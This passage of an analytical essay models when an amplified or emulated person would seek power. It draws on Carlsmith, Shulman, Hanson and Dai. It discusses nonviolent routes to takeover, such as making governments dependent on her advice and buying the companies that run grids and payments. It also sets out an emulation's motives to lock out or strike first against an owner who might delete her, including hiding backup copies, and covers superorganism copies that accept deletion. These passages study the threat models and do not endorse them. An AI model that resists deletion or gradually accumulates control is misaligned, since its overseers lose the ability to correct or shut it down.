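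Bostrom had already rejected a similar idea in 2012, that a superintelligence without competitors would want only enough computing power to run its mind and some virtual reality. He argued that it could use more resources to run faster and longer, create more virtual lives, or build backups and defences. Once it could make self-copying spacecraft, a single successful launch could eventually bring in resources from much of the observable universe, so even a small benefit would be worth the effort. In the model, the palace might raise *b* to 0.99, but the technology that made the palace easy to build could raise *p* above 0.99.

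Dearnaley adds that dictators almost never retire, because they have made too many enemies to be safe without power. If a ruler with no scruples values keeping power at 1, fighting and losing at 0, and resigning at only 0.1 because it probably leads to a trial, he will fight on as long as his chance of keeping power is above 10 per cent. Dearnaley has wondered whether the world would be better off with a comfortable protection scheme for dictators who were ready to retire. If such a scheme raised the value of resigning to 0.8, a ruler with an even chance of keeping power would do better to resign.

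Dearnaley gives no data for his list of desires. Most dictators fought for power, so their desires are poor evidence of what the librarian would want. An endless virtual library and the company of her friends might be enough for her. But relying on virtual palaces is a problem because they work best on people with modest desires, who were less dangerous to begin with.

### People who would not want to rule

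In the model, ruling the world is better than the person's present life, but for many people it might be worse. If success is worth *s* instead of 1, the librarian tries only when *ps* − *c* > *b*. If *s* is no greater than *b*, she never tries, even if she is certain to succeed and has no scruples.

The value of *s* depends on what sort of world the librarian would get by taking over. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* compares being handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom with having to destroy it with nuclear weapons to rule it. Someone who would gladly accept the intact kingdom might not want the ruined one. More ability would probably give the librarian better, less damaging ways to take over, and so raise *s*.

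Amplification would also remove some of the reasons people dislike ruling. The work involves tedious meetings, petitions and quarrels, and a person who hates such things might refuse power to avoid them. An amplified person could leave the meetings to software, so someone put off only by the tedium would no longer have a reason to refuse.

A person who values other people's freedom has a more lasting reason not to seek power, because she wants them to run their own lives. This lowers *s*, because she would value a world she ruled less than one in which people were free, and it raises *c*, because she would have to coerce people to gain power. Greater ability doesn't obviously weaken either effect. But she may have to decide what counts as freedom. If she came to think that people are freer when someone wise protects them from debt, addiction and bad governments, she could take control of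 their affairs and believe she was serving the value that used to restrain her.

Nobody knows how many people would decline to take over the world if they could do it safely and easily. Asking them wouldn't settle the question, because they give up nothing by refusing an imaginary offer.

### Ways around a moral limit

A firm scruple is the only restraint in the table that holds at every value of *p*, but the model treats the strength of the person's moral objection, *c*, as fixed. That strength depends on what the person would have to do to take power, and a more capable person has more ways to take it. Carlsmith thinks this is one reason the classic argument about AI relies so heavily on an agent that could take over very easily and in many different ways. If such an agent refuses to lie, it can look for a way that involves no lying, or none that it would count as lying.

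Suppose the librarian's moral cost is 0.15 because the only way she could take over is by a violent coup. After amplification, she finds a nonviolent way. She gives governments good advice until they stop making decisions without her, and she buys the companies that run their power grids and payment systems. Each step is legal, and most people thank her for it. If this lowers her moral cost to 0.05, she will go ahead once *p* exceeds 0.95. She hasn't become a worse person. She may never even have decided to take over, because she got there through many small decisions rather than the single large one that the model describes.

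How well a scruple restrains someone from seeking power therefore depends on what it forbids. A rule against killing rules out only the routes that involve killing, while an objection to having power over people who can't refuse applies to every route, because every route leads to that kind of power. Carlsmith suggests that if engineers could choose an AI's inhibitions, they could include a general one against taking over along with specific ones against lying and hacking, and the problem of alternative routes might then not be so hard. Nobody can install inhibitions in a biological person that way, though upbringing does something similar less reliably. Even the general objection can be hard to apply, because there is no obvious point at which the librarian's advice becomes rule.

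Carlsmith's framework also distinguishes inhibitions that an agent endorses from those it would remove if it could. An honest person usually wants to be honest, whereas someone with a phobia of lifts would be glad to lose it. If the librarian regards her dislike of coercion as squeamishness and can edit her own mind, she will eventually change *c*.

### Power for good ends

Moral concerns can discourage people from seeking power, but some people seek it because of their conscience. Carlsmith accepts that the classic argument for expecting AIs to seek power applies about as strongly to an AI whose long-term values are exactly right. Such an AI would also have a reason to take over, and people might be pleased with what it did next, but they would no longer be in control.

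Suppose the librarian thinks about malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year, and decides that she could end it if governments had to obey her. She now compares success with the whole world as it is, malaria included, and may put that at 0.5 even though her own life is as pleasant as ever. The firm scruple of 0.15 would have stopped her at any odds when she was thinking only of herself, but now it stops her only until *p* reaches 0.65.

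Her conscience might even make her more likely to act. If she would feel guilty for standing by when she could help, *c* is negative. With *b* at 0.9 and *c* at −0.1, she tries to seize power once *p* exceeds 0.8, while an equally contented person with no conscience would wait until *p* exceeds 0.9. A kind person can therefore be quicker to seize power than an indifferent one, which is a problem for any plan that selects people for amplification by compassion alone.

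Whether this happens depends on how she makes moral decisions. Carlsmith distinguishes agents who judge an action by its results from agents who refuse certain kinds of action. Someone who refuses to lie will not lie today even if telling the truth means she will tell five lies next week. Likewise, a librarian who refuses to seize power will not do it to end malaria, and she isn't trying to minimise the number of coups either. The model can represent her only by making *c* so large that no benefit could outweigh it.

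Other people are much safer with a librarian of this kind, although some people she could have saved may die. But most people who live by such rules make exceptions in an emergency, and someone who can foresee disasters decades ahead will nearly always see an emergency coming.

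## Self-preservation in minds that can be copied and deleted

A librarian who would never seize power to get rich might do it to stay alive. If she runs as software on somebody else's computer, the owner can pause, edit or erase her, perhaps without warning. Most people value staying alive for its own sake and would object strongly to being replaced by someone better, whereas Omohundro's chess robot needs to survive only to win games, so it would have no reason to oppose being replaced by a better player.

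She could protect herself by saving up to buy the computer, hiding a copy of herself elsewhere, or locking the owner out before he acts. None of these requires ambition or cruelty. Most moral codes also allow force in self-defence, so the scruples that would stop her from staging a coup may be much weaker here.

### When she would strike first

Suppose her life is worth 0.9 to her and deletion is worth 0. Let *d* be the chance that the owner deletes her if she does nothing, *p* the chance that she could take over the computer, and *c* the moral cost of trying. A failed attempt ends in deletion. She strikes first if 0.9*p* − *c* > 0.9(1 − *d*), which is the same as

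*p* > (1 − *d*) + *c*/0.9.

| Chance of deletion if she does nothing | No scruples: strikes once *p* exceeds | Firm scruples (*c* = 0.15): strikes once *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | Never |
| 10% | 0.90 | Never |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.27 |

With firm scruples and a contented life, she would not have tried to rule the world for her own benefit, whatever her chance of success. Yet if she were nearly sure that the owner was about to delete her, she would attack even if her chance of success were only slightly better than one in four. The owner can make the same calculation, and if he suspects that she is considering an attack, he has a reason to delete her sooner, which raises *d*.

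Her position resembles that of a dictator who has made too many enemies to retire safely, except that she may have hurt nobody. It gets worse if she succeeds in locking the owner out, because she then has to decide whether it would ever be safe to let him back in, and a promise may not be enough. Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 in return for asylum in Nigeria. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and a court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison for war crimes. His victims had good reason to welcome this, but it also gave other dictators a reason to distrust offers of asylum.

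### Rights, backups and running time

Legal rights would reduce the motive to strike by lowering *d*. Dearnaley wants emulations to have human rights, and gives a practical reason in the comments under *3. Uploading*. He thinks an advanced society can't safely have even a few very disaffected people who have the skill to do massive damage. Under his scheme, each original person would share one vote and one set of rights with all their copies.

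Sharing rights among copies would stop people from winning elections by copying themselves, but it works badly for the right to life. If a thousand copies share one right to life, the owner might claim that he respects it as long as he keeps one of them, so the other 999 might still fear deletion. Rights also help only if the librarian believes that a court would act before the owner erases her.

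Suppose an independent trustee keeps a backup of her, and there is a chance *q* that it will run again one day. Deletion is then worth 0.9*q* to her instead of 0, whether it follows a failed attack or the owner simply decides on it. If she has no scruples, the backup doesn't change when she attacks, because it makes both kinds of deletion less bad by the same amount. But it reduces what she can gain by attacking, so any scruples she has count for more. With *q* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.5, scruples that take only 0.05 off the value of attacking stop her, however likely the attack is to succeed.

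The trustee could also promise to destroy the backup if she attacked. In the same example, a librarian without scruples would then attack only if *p* exceeded 0.95, up from 0.5 without the promise. But the promise gives the trustee power of life and death over her, and she may come to fear the trustee instead.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) tries to use existing economics and other sciences to predict a society of cheap emulations. He calculates that they could afford to archive themselves every five subjective minutes. He also expects most of them to fear mind-theft, because a thief could torture or enslave a stolen copy or learn its secrets. Keeping more backups makes complete loss less likely but theft more likely.

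A stored file isn't living, so the librarian might want guaranteed running time as well. Hanson expects this to be cheap, because someone who worked at a thousand times human speed could retire to human speed for roughly a thousandth of the hardware cost. But he also guesses that the whole era of emulations might last only a year or two by the calendar, in which case a retirement at human speed would last no longer than that. The guarantee would also end if the institution behind it did.

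### What counts as death

A backup comforts the librarian only if she thinks the restored copy would be her, or near enough. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, provided they have the right kind of cause. Two stages of a life are connected if, for example, the later one remembers the earlier one or carries out its plans. They are continuous if a chain of strong connections links them. A woman of eighty may remember nothing from age six, but each year of her life is closely connected to the one before. Karnofsky takes much the same view of digital people in *What counts as death?*.

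The main alternative for an emulation is to regard each running copy as a separate self, whatever it has in common with the others.

| What happens | If each running copy is a separate self | If connection and continuity matter |
|---|---|---|
| She moves to a new computer and the old one is wiped | Death | Survival |
| A copy ends after an hour, while another continues | Death | Much like forgetting an hour |
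| A copy ends after twenty years apart from the others | Death | Close to death |
| Every copy and backup is lost | Death | Death |

In Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person*, a fictional woman named Alice fears death because nobody like her would be left, her story would break off, and the people who care about her would lose her. A copy of Alice that ends after an hour has little to fear on any of these counts. A copy that has spent twenty years apart may have a husband who would lose her and a book she would leave unfinished. Deleting that copy, as in the third row, is only close to death because the other copies still remember her childhood and early career.

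Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives as a copy. The PhilPapers survey includes a question about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. In 2020, 40.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller dies, and 35.2 per cent that the traveller survives. *Who Are You?* (Carroll, 2009) discusses the 2009 figures, which were 31.1 per cent for death and 36.1 per cent for survival. The two surveys covered different groups and counted answers differently, so opinion may not have shifted as much as the figures suggest.

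In the 2020 survey, 54.2 per cent of respondents also said that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, while 27.5 per cent said it would be survival. Some philosophers are evidently more willing to count a biological duplicate as survival than a digital one. The essay *Killed by bad philosophy* argues instead that the self is the pattern of the brain's circuitry and that people who refuse uploading will die because of a mistake.

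The danger depends on what the emulations themselves believe. They won't be a random sample of philosophers, because people who think that scanning would kill them will mostly refuse it. Those who consent to scanning are more likely to hold Parfit's view, though some may consent because they are dying anyway.

Either belief could be dangerous. If the librarian regards every copy as a separate self, then making a thousand copies creates a thousand people with a reason to fight for the computer. If she cares only about continuity, she may accept the deletion of most copies but do almost anything to protect the last backup. She might also delete other people's copies without guilt, because she doesn't count it as killing.

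Hanson says in his talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?* that a short-lived copy could think either that it is about to die or that it just won't remember this part. He expects the second attitude to win because it helps emulations get along. On this account, emulations' views on whether a copy's ending counts as death would depend on which view made them easier to employ.

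### How competition could favour minds that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would change attitudes and also fill the world with superorganisms, whose members accept deletion for the group's sake.

Shulman's argument starts with productivity. People work much better at some times than at others, and not at all while asleep. An emulated translator who works eight hours a day at an average of 60 per cent of her best does the equivalent of 4.8 hours of her best work. Her employer could save her at her sharpest moment, start a copy from that moment for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. The same computer would then do 24 hours of her best work a day, five times as much. Shulman expects severalfold gains on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the employer could save her again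 once she had learned the background.

Deletion also allows a kind of selective breeding. An employer could train a million copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. It could also try changes that mimic drugs or brain surgery, though most of these changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Each improvement would become the starting point for the next round, so the gains could accumulate, unlike those from peak-state copying.

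Emulations would then compete for computers. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs to rent, somebody will make another copy, so wages will fall to the cost of the hardware. If an ordinary copy produces $10 of work an hour and rents its computer for $10, a lineage that accepts deletion and produces $11 can offer $10.50 for the same computer and still make a profit. Copies who refuse deletion and have only their wages to live on can't match that offer. Shulman expects the advantage to be far larger than the 10 per cent in this example.

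The argument also depends on some people being willing to accept deletion. Shulman notes that someone who cares about psychological similarity might mind deletion no more than forgetting a drunken night. He cites the 2009 survey as a sign that many people could come to think this way, though he admits that the teletransporter question is about a person's successors, not copies who exist side by side. The 2020 answers give him less support, but his argument doesn't require a majority, because a handful of willing people could be copied billions of times.

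A person need not hold any special theory of identity either. A soldier who would die for her country might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Even a selfish person has a reason to make her copies less selfish. If she cares equally about two future copies, she wants the first to give up an hour of running time whenever the second would gain two. She can achieve this by training them to care about each other before she lets them separate.

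Selection might not produce quite the minds Shulman describes. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) predicted that evolution would favour uploads who value life even when it is hard or short, since people who would refuse such a life never get copied. But someone who loves life enough to accept a single hour of it may badly want more. An employer needs someone who is glad to begin a short life and also willing to end it, and those traits may not often go together.

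### A first strike that costs 90 per cent of the population

Shulman's most alarming example is a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one made up of self-concerned individuals and the other a superorganism. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's population.

Striking first gives a self-concerned citizen a 90 per cent chance of death. If her present life is worth 1 to her, life after victory would have to be worth more than 10 to justify the gamble. The superorganism only loses workers temporarily. The surviving tenth has to double just over three times to restore the old numbers, which takes about ten weeks if it can double every three weeks. It can then keep growing into the territory it has won.

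The threat of death therefore doesn't deter minds that don't fear it, just as it doesn't deter a suicide bomber. Fear of death might also make the self-concerned side more aggressive. If its citizens thought the superorganism was more than 90 per cent likely to attack, striking first would be better than waiting, even with only a one in ten chance of surviving.

Some things the example leaves out could still deter a superorganism. It would mind losing every saved copy, so a retaliation that threatened all of them would matter to it, even though one that killed 90 per cent would not. The war might also destroy the factories it needs to recover. Hanson similarly argues that emulations who don't fear death would still fear a war's destruction. A superorganism that is willing to lose its members also may not be willing to lose them for every cause. If it were copied from a committed pacifist,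 it would be unmoved by their deaths but would still refuse to kill the other side's members.

### Tyranny and treaties

Human tyrants depend on soldiers who may refuse to fire. A ruler who commanded a superorganism could find one person willing to fire, test her thoroughly, and staff the whole army with copies of her. A fresh copy of the same saved state would replace each soldier after a short period of work, before experience could change her mind. The police could be copies too, with one for every other resident of the country. Shulman observes that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or ban weapons of mass destruction, but could also make an appalling tyranny permanent.

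Shulman thinks the same abilities could help hostile states keep agreements. Countries often refuse inspections because inspectors might carry home military secrets. In his scheme, each side contributes copies to joint inspection teams. The teams run inside a program that everyone can examine, and they may send only short, public messages, in which it is hard to hide codes. They regularly return to their saved states, so they forget everything they have seen except the violations they reported. Many superorganisms could join such a system and eventually form a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level in the world.

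Shulman accepts that this raises the existential risk from a singleton with terrible values, while lowering the existential risk from competition. Without any overall authority, competing lineages might have to adopt every change that raised output, including ones that damaged their sanity or removed what made their lives worth living.

### Hanson's reply

In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that copies who share values could cooperate somewhat better but denies that this leads to groups the size of a civilisation. He argues that loyalty is strongest on small scales, both in nature and in human organisations. The parts of one brain cooperate more than a family does, and a team more than a nation. If shared values were easy to maintain, he would expect to see more of them at large scales. People can also want exactly the same thing and still coordinate badly.

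Specialisation makes sharing harder. If one copy learns surgery and another learns tax law, nobody may know how to merge them afterwards, and a single copy trained in both would be worse at each. The lineage can keep the specialists and risk their values drifting apart along with their skills, or keep resetting everyone to a common version and lose what they learned. Hanson also doubts that copies can be made more loyal without a drawback. Evolution has already shaped people to work in loyal teams, so pushing further might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

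A commenter under the post answers part of this by arguing that the members of a superorganism don't have to agree about everything, as long as each puts the group's orders above her own life. The surgeon and the tax lawyer could disagree about politics and music and still both accept deletion. But that one value could also weaken with experience.

Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would capture most of the gains that Shulman attributes to devotion. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to have its life end when it can no longer pay for itself. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes him as saying, "When life is cheap, death can be cheap as well." He compares the copy's position to that of farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them.

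The contract's weakness is that the person who signs it at nine o'clock gains an hour of work, while the copy who does the work is deleted at ten. By then the copy may regret the bargain, and if she isn't loyal to the lineage, only the owner's control of the computer makes her keep it. Hanson's solution therefore requires less devotion than Shulman's but more force, and it leaves more people with a motive to strike first.

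The two men agree on more than their dispute suggests. In *The Age of Em*, most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three but loses the chance to learn from the work. Copies of the same person form clans whose members trust each other more than family members do. Hanson also expects strong central rulers to become more feasible, partly because leaders can run faster than their subjects and put copies of themselves in positions of trust.

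Bryan Caplan points out on Econlib (2016) that many of the arguments in Hanson's book infer what emulations will do from what humans do in similar situations. Such analogies are least helpful for deletion, because no human has ever faced death while someone with the same memories lived on. According to Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson himself puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. He also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. AI has advanced much faster since then, so cheaper programs might already do most of the work by the time emulations exist. In that case, the struggle over wages that drives both his predictions and Shulman's might never happen.

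### Whether loyal copies would stay loyal

Copies of a saved emulation all start in the same state, so if ten thousand of them pass a test of loyalty, the next one probably will too. Short lives also leave little time for their loyalties to change. Hanson adds that emulations in unusual situations should be especially loyal, because they will suspect that they are in a simulation and that an apparent chance to escape, such as an unlocked door, may be a trap.

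The same suspicion makes the tests less informative. Even if each copy has only a one in a million chance of rebelling during its hour, a billion copies will include about a thousand rebels. Those rebels might be scattered and easy to stop. It would be worse if all the copies shared a weakness, for instance to an argument no tester had thought of. An argument that persuades one copy may persuade every other copy who hears it, whereas an army of different people rarely changes its mind all at once.

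Copies that are loyal to their saved state also preserve its mistakes. If the original person was wrong about whom to obey, resetting her copies every evening keeps any of them from finding out.

### Whether regulation would fail

A government could forbid short-lived copies or guarantee every copy a minimum lifespan. Shulman doubts that such laws would last, because countries without them would grow faster. If two economies started equal, and the unregulated one doubled every four weeks while the regulated one doubled every five, the unregulated economy would be six times larger after a year. The regulated country would then have to copy its rival's laws or risk conquest.

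A country can act on its scruples for much longer when economies grow at ordinary rates. Britain ended slavery in its colonies in the 1830s, while Cuba and Brazil kept growing sugar with slave labour until the 1880s and took much of the market. Britain lost money but kept its independence, because sugar was a small part of its economy and its rivals were growing slowly. Shulman's argument therefore depends on economies that double within weeks. Early emulations would probably be too few and too slow to cause such growth, so governments would have some time to agree on rules. Large computers are also easier to find than people, because they need buildings and a lot of electricity.

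Enforcement would become harder as emulations multiplied. Hanson thinks strong worldwide coordination could limit copying, but only with strong surveillance, which he considers difficult. Shulman suggests police might have to be emulations too, perhaps superorganisms so that their values stay stable. A government that wanted to ban superorganisms might therefore have to create one first. Shulman recommends choosing, testing and training the earliest emulations for benevolence, so that any later superorganisms start from decent people. Resetting could keep the short-lived copies decent, but whoever decides when to save a new version has to keep living and learning rather than being reset.

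## Whether a person's values would survive amplification

People change as they live and learn. Suppose a committee amplifies a kind librarian and finds, a year later, that she no longer holds the values they chose her for. The process might have copied her badly. If she runs fast enough, she might have lived through centuries alone in that year, and her values might have drifted. She might have edited her own mind. Or she might have reasoned from common values to conclusions that everyone else finds intolerable. The experiments on leaders suggest that power could change her too, but the other changes could happen even if power had no effect on her.

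The method of amplification affects which of these concerns matter. A person with a brain implant isn't a copy and won't live through a thousand years of experience within a year, but she can still reason her way to strange conclusions.

### Errors in the copy

A perfect emulation would start with the librarian's values, but engineers won't have perfect data. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording individual neurons throughout a living human brain will probably never be possible. The obvious way to fill the gaps is machine learning, in which a program adjusts the unknown quantities until the emulation works.

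Researchers can easily check that an emulation can hold a conversation or catalogue a book. But a great many settings would probably let it do these things, and very few of them would reproduce how the librarian's own neurons change when she feels guilty, so training is likely to find one that doesn't. Each round then adds ability that didn't come from her. As the emulation gets more capable without getting more human, there is less reason to trust it on the grounds that it is her.

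A fault in an emulation could be hard to spot. If the engineers got the fast electrical signals right but the emulation learned from experience by a rule that no human brain uses, it might still match the original person for the length of a conversation. Her friends would be satisfied at first, but after a few months they might not recognise her.

Neurological patients show that brain damage can change a person's character while leaving their abilities largely intact. Eslinger and Damasio (1985) described a successful accountant, known as EVR, after surgeons had removed a tumour from behind his forehead. He still scored far above average on intelligence tests, and he later did well on tests of moral reasoning, but he lost his job, his savings and two marriages. Liljegren and colleagues (2015) searched the records of people with dementia and found criminal behaviour, such as theft, in 37 per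 cent of patients with a form that attacks the frontal lobes early and in 8 per cent of patients with Alzheimer's disease. None of these patients became a highly capable criminal, but the findings suggest that an emulation could pass tests of intelligence and moral reasoning and still lack something that had made the original person safe.

Engineers could also train the emulation to behave like the librarian. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that predicting a person is harder than being that person. The librarian only picks up one book, while a program that predicts her has to work out how likely she is to pick up each of a hundred. A program that did this very well might have to be cleverer than she is, and, like an actress studying a role, it might have aims of its own.

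Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of learning machines, suggests making the prediction easier. Engineers would first give the program recordings from the librarian's brain made so soon before her choice that they nearly reveal it. They would then use older and older recordings, so that the program has to reproduce more of her thinking. He would start from an untrained program, so that if the attempt failed, the resulting program wouldn't be much cleverer than she is. The program would also have to learn about her without learning to predict everything around her, and Wyeth isn't sure how hard that would be to arrange.

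### A thousand years of small changes

At a thousand times human speed, a faithful copy lives a thousand years in one calendar year. Suppose researchers score many people's values annually and find that each year's scores have a correlation of 0.99 with the next year's. (A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the old scores were no guide to the new ones.)

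If each year's changes simply pile on top of the last, the correlation after *n* years is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 0.00004 after 1,000 years. But perhaps people have a stable core of values and the rest fluctuates around it. Let *s* be the share of the differences between people that comes from the core, and let the rest keep a fraction *a* of its correlation each year. The correlation after *n* years is then

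*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *s* at 0.8 and *a* at 0.95, the correlation after one year is 0.99, as before, but it never falls below 0.8.

| Subjective years | Changes accumulate freely | Stable core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.80 |

A ten-year study could hardly tell these apart, though a fifty-year study might.

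If the librarian's values stay within the ordinary human range, a correlation near zero would make her like somebody picked at random, and the committee would lose only the benefit of having chosen her. If nothing keeps her within that range, she could become unlike anyone who has ever lived. The correlation also doesn't reflect changes that everybody shares, so it would stay at 1 if all emulations grew crueller at the same rate.

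For real adults, 0.99 is a reasonable guess for the correlation from one year to the next. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 long-term studies of personality. The correlation between people's scores about seven years apart rose from 0.54 in the college years to around 0.74 after the age of fifty. Some of the gap between these figures and 1 comes from imprecise questionnaires. If a questionnaire taken twice in one week would give a correlation of only 0.8, then 0.74 over seven years corresponds to about 0.99 a year. Values seem to be similarly stable. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealand adults for three years and found that their values changed fairly little.

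Longer studies find more change. Damian and colleagues (2019) compared the personalities of 1,795 Americans in high school and fifty years later. The average correlation between the two was 0.31 after correcting for imprecise measurement, which is lower than the figures in either column of the table. Much of the change may have come before the age of thirty, though. The participants had also matured on average, which is mildly encouraging.

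Fraley and Roberts (2005) argued that correlations of this kind level off above zero as the gap between tests grows, which would be evidence for a stable core. But the longest studies cover about sixty years, so projecting their results to a thousand years relies on the model holding far beyond the data.

Adults may also keep their values because they keep their surroundings. In the 1930s, many women from conservative families moved to the left while studying at Bennington College in Vermont, and most were still on the left in 1984. After college, they tended to choose husbands and friends who agreed with them. An emulation would lose most of her old surroundings on the first day, and might then choose new ones that changed her values further in whatever direction they had started to shift.

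A person's own forecast of whether her values would survive amplification wouldn't help much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people and found that people of every age reported having changed a good deal over the past decade but expected to change little over the next.

### Isolation

A fast emulation could also be lonely, since a friend at ordinary speed would seem to take hours to finish a sentence. Most evidence on the effects of long isolation comes from prisons. Grassian (1983) interviewed prisoners held in solitary confinement in Massachusetts and reported hallucinations, panic and violent fantasies. A later study in Colorado followed prisoners for a year and found that most of those in isolation did not get worse, though critics have disputed its data. Prisoners are also locked up against their will, often with little to do, so some of the harm may come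 from those conditions rather than from isolation.

In the 1950s, Donald Hebb's group at McGill University paid students to lie in a small room wearing goggles and padded cuffs. Most gave up within days. While they were inside, the researchers played them recordings arguing that ghosts and telepathy are real. The recordings swayed these students more than students who had not been isolated. If isolation makes people easier to persuade, an isolated emulation could be easily swayed by whoever still talks to her, or by her own worst ideas.

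Some people keep their scruples in isolation, though. Christopher Knight lived alone in the Maine woods for 27 years and spoke to almost nobody. He committed about a thousand burglaries to feed himself, but he never hurt anyone, and after his arrest in 2013 he said he was ashamed of stealing. This is only one case, and Knight had chosen to be alone.

The librarian could have copies of herself for company, but this might separate her from everyone else. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. They reported conflicts with mission control much more often than with each other. A group of copies would agree with each other more than those men did, and people outside the group would seem to take weeks to reply.

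### Edits to one's own mind

The librarian might change herself on purpose, to remember more or tire less. An edit can have side effects on her values even if she wants to keep them. Doctors already see this with Parkinson's drugs that imitate dopamine. The drugs are prescribed to help with movement, but dopamine also helps to determine what people want. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients and found problems such as compulsive gambling, shopping and eating in 17 per cent of those who took such drugs and 7 per cent of those who didn't.

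An emulated person could undo a bad edit by restoring a saved copy of herself, but only if she still regarded the edit as bad. Similarly, a gambler who enjoys gambling may not want to be cured. Yudkowsky writes that he would take a pill to repair his ability to care about other people if he learned it was damaged, but he concedes that some psychopaths might refuse one. Someone whose edit had removed her concern for others might also refuse to restore her old version, so the decision shouldn't be hers alone.

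Small edits are riskier than large ones. The librarian would reject a change that removed most of her concern for strangers, but she might accept a better memory that reduced it by 2 per cent. A hundred such edits would leave her with 13 per cent of her original concern, though each would have made only a small difference. She could protect herself by comparing the result of each proposed edit with her original self. If she allowed a total loss of 10 per cent, she would stop after the fifth edit. But if the same limit applied to gains, it would also stop her from becoming much kinder.

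Edits to a mind get harder to check as they make it cleverer. If the librarian could predict every decision of a cleverer version of herself, that version wouldn't be cleverer. She can't check all its answers, so she has to judge it by how it thinks. Wyeth would put this problem off for as long as possible by having emulations write ordinary software whose workings they understand. A calculator makes a person better at arithmetic without changing what she cares about. But he doubts that tools alone would let emulations keep up with other kinds of AI.

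### Situations that values never met

Even someone who never edits her own mind has to apply her values to new situations. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data, and people can design inputs, called adversarial examples, to fool them. In "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" (2018), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, sees no reason to think human values are different. People learned their values from a narrow range of situations, and outside that range their judgments might be more or less random.

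Dai writes about people with helpful AI systems, but an amplified person would face similar problems. She might gain power so quickly that her moral development couldn't keep up. New pleasures could overwhelm some part of her motivation, as video games already do for some players. While trying to work out what she most wants, she might also search through millions of arguments and settle on one that is extremely persuasive but wrong, because such a search selects for persuasiveness rather than truth.

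The other problem Dai considers neglected is deliberate manipulation. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target does what he wants, but a defender has the much harder task of telling manipulation from useful information. The librarian could stop the attack by refusing to listen to anybody, but then nobody could correct her mistakes. Dai adds that minds with simple aims have an advantage because they know exactly what to protect, whereas a thoughtful person who is unsure of her values is always open to a new argument.

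One objection is that it is unclear what it would mean for the librarian's values to give a wrong answer. A zoologist can correct a program that mistakes a panda for a gibbon, but the librarian's values seem to be their own standard. Perhaps she has no complete set of true values, only reactions that others can summarise in several ways. Even so, people recognise some of their own judgments as mistakes. Someone who leaves a cult may say that it misled her about what mattered, and may attribute this to sleepless nights and a lack of outside friends.

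People also have a defence that many programs lack, in that their instincts and explicit reasoning can check each other. If someone's grand theory implies that she should kill a whole class of people for the sake of a golden age, revulsion may stop her. But instinct and reasoning can fail in the same direction, as with Nazism, which had theories and also appealed to feelings. Enough confidence in one can also override the other. An emulation who edited out her revulsion would lose this check on her theory.

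"Morality is Scary" (2021) extends Dai's worry to the process of reflection. He thinks that few people besides moral philosophers know they may be confused about morality and want to reason their way to something better, and that AI researchers tend to imagine people in general are like this. In his view, most people take their values from groups in which they compete for respect, and such competition can reward ever more extreme devotion, as it did among the Red Guards in China in the 1960s. He writes that part of him fears a future with solved AI alignment more than one in which a machine kills everybody, because people who got exactly what they wanted might cause enormous suffering.

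A commenter replied that philosophers also play a status game, in a group that respects different things. That may make reflection look worse, but it also suggests that a status game can reward honesty and care if the group is a good one. Dai points out that people avoid the subject because admitting that they hold a moral view for status would lower their status. He thinks a solution needs a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy, that would show people the right way to reflect and convince nearly everyone. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he was still discussing whether such a breakthrough must come first. If he is right, raising the librarian's intelligence would not be enough, because she might use it to gain status in her group.

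### Ordinary values taken to extremes

Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile. If a powerful machine had nearly all human values but lacked boredom, it might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. More generally, two slightly different ways of ranking outcomes can agree about ordinary choices but disagree completely about which possible outcome is best. AI researchers call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

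Carlsmith, in "An even deeper atheism" (2024), applies this argument to humans. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of perfect bliss inside a simulation, which Yudkowsky thinks would lack nearly everything of value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, both give to famine relief. But with the power to rearrange galaxies, classical utilitarians might fill them with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer them empty. If extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values produces worthless results, then most people's values are wrong from one another's point of view, and no one can trust anyone else with the future.

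Taken to its extreme, the fragility argument would also rule out trusting a person's future self. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might alter her values slightly, so only her present self would be fit to rule, and only for a moment. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many humans would produce a far better future than a machine that wanted paperclips. But he argues that anyone who uses the fragility argument against machines has to explain why it doesn't apply to people.

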